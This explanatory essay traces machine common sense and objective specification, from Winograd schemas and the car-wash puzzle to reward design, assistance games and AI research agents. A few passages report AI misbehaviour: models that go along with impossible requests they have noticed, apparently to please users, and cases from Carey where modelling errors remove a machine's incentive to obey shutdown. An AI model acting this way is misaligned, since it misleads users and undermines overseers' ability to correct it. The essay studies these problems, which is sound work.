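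Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, had already proposed a test in 2010. In its best-known question, the test-taker reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and must say what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", the answer is the suitcase. Levesque called such pairs Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a sentence about demonstrators much like Lenat's.

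Because changing one word reverses the answer, a program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right half the time on average. The rules also excluded pairs that a program could solve through word associations. A sentence about a racing car passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" would be too easy, since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the schemas over a month in 2010, at about three an hour.

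Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report the later results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. At a competition in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58% on a set of similar pronoun questions. In 2018, language models did no better on Winograd schemas than a program that always gave the most frequent answer. By May 2019 a model reached 72.5% on the standard set, and by November another reached 90.1%, compared with about 95% for people.

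Kocijan and colleagues, who include several of the challenge's organisers, concluded that the challenge was easy for people to do and easy to mark but did not test common sense adequately. Simple word patterns were enough to answer 13.6% of the standard questions. For instance, people often repair roofs and seldom repair trees, which is enough to work out what "it" means when a tree has fallen through a roof and someone has to get it repaired. Developers had also trained some models on similar questions, and parts of the test may have appeared in the training text. The questions covered only a small part of everyday knowledge and included hardly anything about crafts or farming.

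They also thought they had been wrong to assume that a program would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to just because people use it to do so. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence. Their conclusion describes a case of Goodhart's law, in which the schemas were a proxy that stopped measuring common sense once people tried to do well on them.

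The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it was. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the most critical analysis they cite was of models trained specifically on the task, and does not apply to later models that learned only from ordinary text. They also think it possible, perhaps likely, that large models would solve schemas on subjects missing from the collection. A model that can do this has at least some usable knowledge about containers, even if it learned it differently from how people do.

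Kocijan and colleagues suggested a better test, which was to give a program a long document and ask open questions about it, or to give it a new task in spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. But such work is hard to mark automatically, as Kocijan and colleagues foresaw, so replacing the easy test brings back the problem of specifying what a good answer is. Meanwhile, *BrainBench* (2026) notes that models perform at nearly human level on most of the older common-sense benchmarks, including one that asks which of two ways to cut a piece of glass is better.

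### What next-word prediction rewards

None of this progress required an objective for common sense. The loss in a language model's first stage of training is just −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next word. Suppose the text so far is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the suitcase is too", and the only plausible next words are "small" and "large". A model that has learned nothing about containers might give each word a probability of 0.5. The next word is "small", so that model's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, while a model that gives "small" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05.

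Confidence alone would not achieve this, because other texts contain the opposite case:

| Model | Loss on "the suitcase is too small" | Loss on "the trophy is too large" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both words 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always gives "small" 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.52 |
| Gives the right word 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

To do well on both sentences, a model has to base its prediction on which object is supposed to go inside the other. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network tracks this, although nobody has written a rule about containers or a score that measures knowledge of them.

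Lenat was right that people seldom write down obvious facts, but these facts still affect what people write. Few books state that people must be awake to eat. Yet when a character in a story falls asleep, the next sentence rarely describes that character eating soup, and a model that assigns such a sentence a high probability will have a higher loss. The objective therefore rewards any knowledge that helps predict the next word, including knowledge the text never states.

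Training of this kind also removes the need to list which facts are relevant to which situation. Much of the frame problem's philosophical importance comes from the assumption that a mind works by drawing inferences from stored sentences, which a neural network need not do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think the problem arises for networks too. If so, it has limited AI much less than Dreyfus and Fodor expected. Lenat's claim about statistics was true only of the simple word counts available in 1995.

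The fourth premise is still literally true, since there is no objective function for common sense. But the conclusion also depends on the assumption that a system becomes good at something only when it is trained on an objective for that thing, and this assumption is false. Language models are deep networks, and training on a one-line objective has given them much of the knowledge that Cyc's staff entered by hand. The conclusion that deep learning alone will not yield common sense is therefore false in its strong form.

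People wrote the text that the common sense came from, but they did not have to specify the common sense itself, which was the step that seemed impossible. People also chose the objective, so the third premise is unaffected. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni compared machine learning to baby penguins, which eat what their parents catch and chew for them. He said that people define the problem and the representation, and that the machine does only the "last mile" of finding regularities in the data.

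The objective also differs from what users want. A model achieves the lowest loss by matching what people write, including their errors and habits. If most writing about trips of 50 metres favours walking, training will reward a tendency to recommend walking. Training rewards whatever lowers the loss, whether that is a word association or an understanding of the situation. Developers then use preference learning to move the model towards answers that people like, but this corrects such habits only where the people judging the answers happen to encounter and notice them.

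### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026 a short puzzle spread across social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the nearest car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 chose "drive". When Wunderlich asked each model ten more times, only five were right every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 33 were wrong on all ten runs.

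A polling company asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the 53 models did better than that, and GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers out of ten.

Wunderlich's company, Opper, sells access to AI models, and his article recommends Opper's product as a remedy, so the company has an interest in the result. But independent researchers have found the same failure. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times and never got the right answer. Wunderlich also got no right answers from that model.

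The figure for people is harder to interpret. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News say the polling company shows its questions in mobile apps, to users who answer them to skip an advertisement and have no incentive to be right. Some of the 28.5% who chose "walk" may have tapped a button without thinking. The poll shows that quick answers to this question are often wrong, but it isn't a good measure of how many people lack the relevant common sense.

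### Was the question unfair?

Some people blamed the question, because nobody normally asks whether to take a car to a car wash, and a listener might assume the speaker has something else in mind, such as checking the queue. One Hacker News commenter thought it reasonable to read it as asking whether such a short drive was worth the bother. In IBM Think's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the IBM scientist Marina Danilevsky describes the challenge as a test of whether a model can tell what a user intends. A model could ask users what they mean, but she points out that people would soon tire of one that always did.

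The models' own explanations count against this defence. In Wunderlich's test, the models that answered wrongly gave the same few reasons: 50 metres is a short distance, and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. It evidently understood that the user wanted to wash the car there but lost track of where the car was. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the first run because producing the food that a walker burns causes pollution. It gave the same argument on the next ten runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

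A fairer test would use questions that people agree on and check whether a model gives the right answer for the right reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *The Model Says Walk*. They point out that a model might answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it defaults to driving as the safe answer to any such question. To separate the two, they changed one fact so that the car was no longer needed, as when someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can walk.

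Their benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs. In one, the only change is that the object to be moved is a lamp instead of a couch. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best action in each version, which answers much of the complaint about odd questions. The score, which they call selectivity, is

S = p_A − p_R,

where p_A is how often the model chooses the cautious action when the requirement applies, and p_R is how often it does so when the requirement is absent. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so it scores zero. Some of the results were:

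| | Cautious when the requirement applies (p_A) | Cautious when it is absent (p_R) | Selectivity, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The best model matched the raters, though the raters' score is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the questions. Most of the other models scored well when the requirement applied, partly because they were too cautious in general. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it wrongly identified one in nearly a fifth of its answers.

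Questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. The ten models chose the right action 73% of the time on these questions when the requirement applied, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of requirement. On average, the models recommended driving only 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. So the viral question pointed to a real weakness, but one that was worse than models showed with other requirements. Li and colleagues used versions from July 2026 for the models they reached through developers' services, and later models may do better. Danilevsky says that the original question no longer works at all, because models have since learned the answer.

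### Knowing a requirement and using it

Li and colleagues also looked at how seven open models weighed distance against the need for the car. They computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, so a positive s favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near. A model that understood the car wash would favour driving at every distance. Instead, s fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and was lower by a roughly constant amount for the car wash. In six of the models, the preference for walking was strong enough at short range to outweigh this, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

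The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. For coffee 10 metres away, its s was 0.9. The car wash lowered that by about 2.5, to −1.6, which was enough to produce the right answer. In all seven models, the need to have the car there was one consideration among others, when it should have determined the answer.

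If models have the knowledge but give it too little weight, a reminder should help. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to state the situation, task, action and result before answering, and its success rate rose from 0% to 85%. Giving it details about the user's car and where it was parked instead raised the rate to only 30%. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same instruction. When that instruction was part of a longer set, of the kind companies give their products, the success rate fell to 30% with one set and 0% with another.

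These studies used a single question, so they couldn't show whether the prompt made the model more sensible or only more inclined to say "drive". On CORE-100, Li and colleagues tried three general prompts with four models, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, by 0.04. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the most prominent object or place in the question was unavailable. It made DeepSeek R1 far more cautious when caution wasn't needed, and the model's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

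Grading such tests can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues gave a language model the hidden requirement and asked it to mark answers to both versions of the questions. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong when the requirement no longer applied. With instructions that contained only the question and the right answer, it made no errors. A judge with a rubric can therefore fail at common sense too, by applying a criterion where it doesn't belong.

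Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, report some direct evidence that the knowledge is present inside the network. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of two open models. It correctly identified whether the hidden requirement applied in 94.5% of cases for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied the activity from a prompt that stated the requirement into the model as it worked on a prompt that did not. In Qwen3-14B this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 (e^6.4). In GPT-OSS-20B it made almost no difference, so that model seems to encode the requirement without using it.

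These experiments covered only two models, and the classifier may have partly detected differences in wording between the two kinds of prompt. But if the interpretation is right, the network contains the fact that a car must be at the car wash, and the model fails to treat it as the relevant fact. The remaining difficulty is then more like Fodor's question about relevance than Lenat's about knowledge.

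### Broader tests

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on a wider range of everyday knowledge, using 1,145 impossible requests. Each request included numbers that invited a calculation. For example, a user might want to carry water in a slotted spoon, buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or pay with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model had to point out the problem and decline to produce a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time, and eight models passed less than 30% of the time.

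These scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote the requests to make a strong model fail. The more informative result is that models often noticed the problem but went along with the request anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in 86.2% of the cases where it had noticed the problem. Models could often supply the relevant facts when asked about them without the surrounding task. But Wu and colleagues tested this on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the model noticed nothing.

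A model that detects an impossible request and still answers it may be over-optimised to please. Preference learning could encourage this if judges prefer a confident plan to a refusal. Part of the failure would then come from the learned objective rather than from missing knowledge.

AI agents similarly depend on what people state when the work is harder. *FDE-Gym* (October 2026), a benchmark in which agents build systems for a client, compares the same 20 tasks with and without the constraints written out. With them, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82. When the models had to find the constraints themselves, their scores fell by 0.28 on average. Making the request vague, and then misleading, lowered scores by only another 0.04, which could be due to chance. A person new to the job would probably not know all the constraints either, so only part of the fall can reflect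 a lack of common sense.

### Whether scale is enough

Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, both long-standing critics of deep learning, assessed the Winograd challenge with Kocijan and others. They wrote, at about the time ChatGPT appeared, that there was little evidence that language models could consistently reason well with common sense. They thought AI was more likely to fail conspicuously when discussing a pot knocked off a counter than when discussing whether machines could be conscious. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, an obituary, Marcus did not expect Cyc to replace language models, but argued that the work Cyc attempted, getting machines to represent and reason about common sense, "still must be done".

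Etzioni took a similar view in 2020, telling Stanford HAI that GPT-3, then the best-known language model, did not understand a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does. He saw its simple objective as a warning sign, because computing the probability of the next word did not amount to reading. He also pointed out that children can start using a word after hearing it once. But he left open whether such models might be another route to intelligence, as a Boeing 747 flies without being like a bird.

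A little earlier, Ford had put the opposing view to Etzioni, that common sense would emerge by itself from enough data and better learning. The results since then are the kind of data Etzioni had said was missing. They support the optimists' view that common sense can emerge from prediction, but also the sceptics' doubts about its reliability.

It is less clear that greater scale will remove the remaining failures. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best general reasoners also tended to avoid the most traps, which suggests that further progress will help. But newer or larger models did not always do better on the car wash problem. GPT-5 answered correctly seven times out of ten, its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did, and the small Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite always did. Among the open models that Li and colleagues examined, the preference for walking did not steadily weaken with size.

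More computation when a model answers may not be enough either. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, told IBM Think that the models that failed were typically small or had their "thinking" mode switched off, and that models were more likely to succeed when they could work on the problem for longer. Li, Krishnan and Padman tested this on four models by raising the limit on thinking from 256 tokens (short pieces of text) to 16,384. The extra thinking hardly changed the balance between the two kinds of error, and even at the lowest limit the models usually acted as if the hidden requirement were present when it was absent.

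## Whether a machine can find the objective itself

Simon thought that structuring a problem was itself problem solving. If he was right, writing an objective is a search through possible objectives, and a machine that searches well might not need people to supply one. Machines now write or infer several kinds of objectives, and for each kind we can ask how they tell a good one from a bad one.

### Meno's paradox

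In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Meno asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would recognise it if they found it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma. People have no need to look for what they already know, and they can't look for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

Socrates responds by giving an unschooled enslaved boy a geometry puzzle. He draws a square with sides of 2 feet and an area of 4 square feet, and asks how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy suggests 4 feet, but that gives an area of 16. He then suggests 3, which gives 9. Socrates draws the original square's diagonal, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has an area of 8. Socrates concludes that the boy's soul was remembering something it had known before birth.

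Polanyi saw the paradox as evidence for tacit knowledge, since people seem to sense that they are getting closer to a discovery they can't yet describe. Simon answered him in a short 1976 paper, *The Meno Paradox*. He argued that to look for something, we need only a way of producing candidates and a test for recognising the right one. We don't need to know the answer or have a procedure sure to find it. The boy had such a test, because he could work out the area of each square he proposed and compare it with 8.

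This seems right for any problem that has a test, but many ill-structured problems lack one. A machine looking for the right objective would need a way to test objectives. In Simon's 1973 account, the criteria come from memory, which leaves open how they got there. In practice, the test might come from an existing score, a description in words, a person who answers questions, or the world's response to the machine's actions.

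### Rewards that language models write

A machine has the most help when a score for the finished task already exists but is a poor teacher. Suppose a simulated robot hand has to spin a pen, and its score is the number of successful spins. The score stays at zero until the hand manages a spin, so engineers usually write a second reward that gives credit for partial progress. Booth and colleagues' experts often got this kind of reward wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the job to the language model GPT-4:

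1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a short description of the task, then writes 16 different reward functions as small programs.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a robot on each one.
3. The system ranks the trained robots by the task's own score, such as running speed or the number of successes.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with statistics on how the training went, and writes 16 more. The cycle runs five times.

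Eureka's rewards did better on 83% of 29 simulated tasks than those written by the reinforcement-learning researchers who had designed the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The comparison somewhat favours Eureka, which could try 80 rewards in a run and check each against the score later used for the comparison. Still, the result shows that writing a reward can be done by search, and that a machine can do this search better than specialists.

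Ma and colleagues automated the part of specification that makes an objective easy to learn from. People had already decided what counted as success, and the system relied on their score in step 3. If the score for running speed had ignored whether the robot damaged its joints, nothing in the score would have steered Eureka towards protecting them.

*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automated more of the process. It discovered the learning rule itself, including what an agent should try to predict, and that rule outperformed the ones researchers had designed by hand on a standard set of Atari video games. But the system kept whatever raised the agents' total reward, which the games already defined.

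When nobody has a score to optimise, a description of the desired behaviour may be enough. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-3 as the reward function. One test was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Suppose a user wants an agent that refuses any offer below 30%. The prompt contains the user's examples of good and bad decisions, followed by the agent's latest decision. GPT-3 predicts whether the user would approve, and a short program converts that prediction into a reward of 1 or 0.

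Kwon and colleagues found that GPT-3 judged decisions accurately when given a single example and a brief explanation. Without the explanation, its accuracy fell by an average of 32%, so the explanation supplied much of the objective. Users did not need a formula, but they still had to know what they wanted and say something about it. Rubrics that a language model writes from a question depend on people in a similar way.

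### From a business problem to a mathematical one

Operations researchers spend much of their time turning a manager's description of a problem into an objective and a list of constraints. Suppose a firm says: "We have 100 parcels to deliver tomorrow. A van carries 30 and costs €80 for the day. A cargo bike carries 8 and costs €25. Keep the cost down." If v is the number of vans and b the number of bikes, the problem is to minimise

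80v + 25b, subject to 30v + 8b ≥ 100, with v and b whole numbers of at least 0.

A language model can write this in seconds, and a standard solver then finds the cheapest plan. Typical mistakes include leaving out a condition that the text only implies and getting the direction of a constraint wrong:

| Version of the problem | Best plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 vans and 5 bikes | €285 |
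| Without the whole-number condition | 3⅓ vans | €267 |
| "At most 100 parcels" instead of "at least 100" | No vehicles | €0 |

The solver finds a true optimum in all three versions. Anyone would notice the mistake in the last version, but the middle version is more dangerous because a manager who rounds 3⅓ up to 4 vans pays €320 and may never learn that a cheaper plan existed.

In *ORLM* (2024), Huang, Tang and colleagues trained a small language model for this kind of work. It solved about 86% of NL4Opt, a set of short word problems, but only 38% of IndustryOR, a set of 100 problems from industry. Today's models are far stronger, so the gap between the two scores is more useful than the scores themselves. Longer descriptions leave more for the reader to connect and infer.

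*A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (Xiao et al., 2025) reports surprisingly high error rates in the answer keys of the standard benchmarks. The benchmark writers had the intended problem in front of them and still often recorded a wrong formulation or answer. This supports the view that specifying is error-prone, and it means machines may compare better with people on this task than their scores suggest.

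The firm in the example had already decided to minimise cost. A model's translation of the description, even if perfect, will not show whether the firm would pay €35 more to avoid sending five cyclists out in a storm.

### Asking the person

A machine could ask the user about details missing from the objective. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues removed details from real bug reports and gave the shortened versions to programming agents. A second language model, which had the full report, played the user and answered questions. Asking helped the agents considerably, but they had difficulty telling complete reports from incomplete ones, so they were bad at judging when to ask.

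Choosing the question can also be harder than solving the problem. Belinda Li, Been Kim and Zi Wang (2025) tested this in *QuestBench* with problems that each lacked exactly one necessary fact. A simple one might say that Anna has twice as many apples as Ben and ask how many Anna has, so the model has to ask how many Ben has. The best models did very well on school mathematics but chose the right question only 40–50% of the time in logic and planning, even on problems they could solve once they had the missing fact. These models date from early 2025 and later ones may well do better, but the result is still some of the clearest evidence that completing a specification and optimising it are different skills.

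Both experiments assume that somebody has the answer. The simulated user had the full bug report, and every QuestBench problem had one fact that would complete it. An architect's client, however, may not know whether they want a courtyard until they see a drawing of one. Good questions can then help the client form a preference, but there is no existing answer to compare the result with.

### Games without a stated goal

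The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize launched in March 2026, gives an agent no instructions and no one to ask. At each step, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of legal actions, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The agent has to work out from experience what the shapes are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

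The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people who were also playing for the first time. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, according to Zeng and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the scores that ARC Prize released on 4 December:

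| Model | Standard setup | With the developer's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The columns differ in what a model retains. In the standard setup it carries forward only the notes it saves, while the adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. People remember their reasoning between moves, so the adapter arguably allows the fairer comparison with them. The standard setup is better for comparing models with each other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July.

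ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how an earlier version of Astra played. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, though Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch.

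These results refute the idea that a machine can pursue only a goal that somebody has stated to it. ARC Prize tests four abilities, including "goal-setting", meaning identifying the states to aim for when rewards are rare. But a designer had already written a winning condition into each game, and the agent learns that it has guessed correctly when it completes a level. ARC Prize also checked that people could solve every game, so the goals are probably ones that a human player finds natural. In Simon's terms, the agent can test whether it has reached the goal but cannot see the condition being tested. A planner choosing a freeway route has no such test, because nothing comparable to completing a level happens when the route is right.

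### Keeping the machine uncertain

Another approach accepts that any written objective will be wrong somewhere, and has the machine treat it as evidence about what people want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. Write w for the true reward and w̃ for the one the designer wrote. The machine applies Bayes' rule:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) · P(w).

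Here P(w) is the probability the machine assigned to w beforehand, and P(w̃ | w) is the probability that a designer who wanted w would write w̃. The machine assigns a high value to P(w̃ | w) when w̃ leads to behaviour that scores well on w *in the environment the designer had in mind*.

In the main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and the robot then encounters lava. The same reward would have worked on a map without lava whether the designer hates lava or loves it, so the reward gives no evidence about lava, and a robot that avoids risk goes round it. A robot that took the reward literally would treat the omission as a value of zero and might walk straight through. The method therefore deals directly with requirements that nobody thinks to list. However, the robot would consider a flower bed the designer never thought of just as risky as the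 lava, so in a new place it may avoid nearly everything.

In an **assistance game**, a person and a machine try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and Russell made it the basis of his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine has to learn the reward from what the person says and does, so asking a question becomes a move in the game, and the machine weighs its benefits and drawbacks as it would for any other move.

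For example, suppose a route planner could leave the farthest village off today's round. This saves €20 if nobody there is expecting a parcel today, but loses €60 in goodwill if the firm has promised a delivery. The planner thinks there is a 20% chance of a promise, and a question to the dispatcher costs €2 of the dispatcher's time. Compared with simply driving to the village, the options are worth:

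- Skip the village: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = €4.
- Ask, then skip it only if there was no promise: 0.8 × 20 − 2 = €14.

Asking is better by €10, because it avoids the bad outcome and keeps the good one. If the planner put the chance of a promise at 1%, skipping would be worth €19.20 and asking €17.80, so it would not ask. With these numbers, asking is the best choice when that chance is between about 3% and 90%. The method therefore also addresses Danilevsky's worry that people would tire of a machine that always asked what they meant.

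*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a machine unsure of its objective has a reason to let a rational person switch it off. If an action has unknown value U and doing nothing is worth zero, letting the person decide is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the max(E[U], 0) the machine gets by deciding alone.

The method has also begun to work on larger problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a Minecraft-like world. The assistant inferred which of more than 10^400 possible houses a person had in mind from what they had built so far. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish.

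The main objection is that somebody has to specify the model of the person. In the van example, the planner assumed that the dispatcher always knows about promises. If the dispatcher is wrong 40% of the time, whichever the true answer is, asking is worth only

0.8 × 0.6 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.4 × 60 − 2 = €2.80,

which is less than skipping the village without asking. A planner that wrongly trusts the dispatcher will still expect €14. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here, since the planner can't learn from behaviour alone how often people are mistaken.

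A worse error is to leave a possibility out. If the planner's designer never thought of promises, the planner assigns zero probability to the possibility that promises matter, and it cannot correctly interpret any answer or protest about one. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases in which errors of this kind removed a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The designer of an assistance game no longer has to write down what people want, but does have to write down everything they might want and how it shows in their behaviour. This is an improvement, because including a possibility is easier than giving it exactly the right weight. However, the designer can still omit something that matters, just as when writing down a single objective.

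### Is finding what matters computable?

Some researchers think that no machine could take over the whole task. In *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024), the biologist Johannes Jaeger, the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke and their colleagues argue that living things turn ill-defined problems into well-defined ones all the time, and that no algorithm can completely capture how they do so. **Relevance realisation** is their term for picking out what matters from everything a creature could attend to. The argument goes roughly as follows:

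1. An algorithm works in a "small world", where somebody has already defined the possible situations and moves.
2. Living things inhabit a "large world", in which nobody can list everything that might be relevant.
3. Before a creature can apply any rule, it therefore has to reduce the large world to a small one.
4. An algorithm for this step would need a defined set of features to choose from, and so would already be in a small world.
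5. Organisms escape the regress because they continually build and maintain themselves. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without it. This self-production is circular in a way that Jaeger and colleagues think no formal system can fully express.

The fourth step resembles Dreyfus's argument that rules for recognising a situation need further rules without end. One reply is that the regress can end in something other than a rule. Evolution gave the bacterium its response to sugar by keeping the variants that survived, and training gives a neural network its sensitivities by adjusting weights. Neither process starts from a list of relevant features. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that a programmer still chooses the form of the network's inputs and the loss, so training takes place in a small world from the start. They could say the same of ARC-AGI-3, with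 its 64-by-64 grid and list of legal actions.

The fifth step depends on an older, disputed claim by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that circular self-production is not computable. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) uses the lambda calculus, a formal language that can express the same computations as a computer, to represent the kind of circularity Rosen described. Circular definitions are common in programming, and many run without difficulty.

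Even if the conclusion is true, the word "completely" limits what it rules out. No program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers routinely prove that particular programs will. Similarly, a machine might formulate most of the problems people care about even if no algorithm can formulate all of them. We therefore can't infer from Jaeger and colleagues' argument how far machines will get in practice.

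Their point about the bacterium seems more useful than the claim about computation. Some outcomes are good or bad for the bacterium whatever anyone thinks, so it has a standard that nobody had to supply. Whether a machine could have its own standard is a separate question from whether it can serve ours. For example, a route planner can find out which villages are expecting parcels without caring about parcels itself.

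### Doing research and choosing it

Researchers have to decide what to work on as well as do the work, so research is a good place to look for machines that set their own objectives. OpenAI has measured how its own researchers use agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results from November. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were also delegating a different mix of tasks by October, so part of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate.

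*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Inference code has fairly clear tests, such as whether it gives the same output faster, so a clear objective doesn't make a task easy for an agent.

All of these figures count tasks that a researcher had already chosen and described. An agent that completed 100% of them could still be unable to decide which were worth doing. There is much less evidence about whether agents can make that choice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides research into six phases. The first, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text agents produced, and people still set the priorities and judged which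 ideas to pursue. However, the share of text is a poor measure of influence, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence.

Researchers gave a more mixed account in interviews reported by The Rundown AI. They criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to generate key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. So agents already propose some of the directions that research takes, but people chose the project's purpose, a more capable model, and decide which proposals to adopt.

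Measurements at Anthropic have a similar limit. The Rundown AI reports that, by the company's own estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a person still chooses the task. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that such gains may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

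A machine that chose its own research problems would need some standard for a good problem. In *Problem Learning*, Zhang (2021) describes defining problems as the last part of machine learning that researchers have left mostly unautomated, and proposes that machines learn to find new problems from data or by exploring. A machine might start from its failures, or combine and generalise problems it already has. But Zhang would let it choose only problems that are both valid and ethical. Predicting who is about to quit their job may have to be excluded, while predicting life expectancy could be allowed if people handle it with extreme care. Somebody has to decide which problems are acceptable, and an employer and its staff might well disagree.
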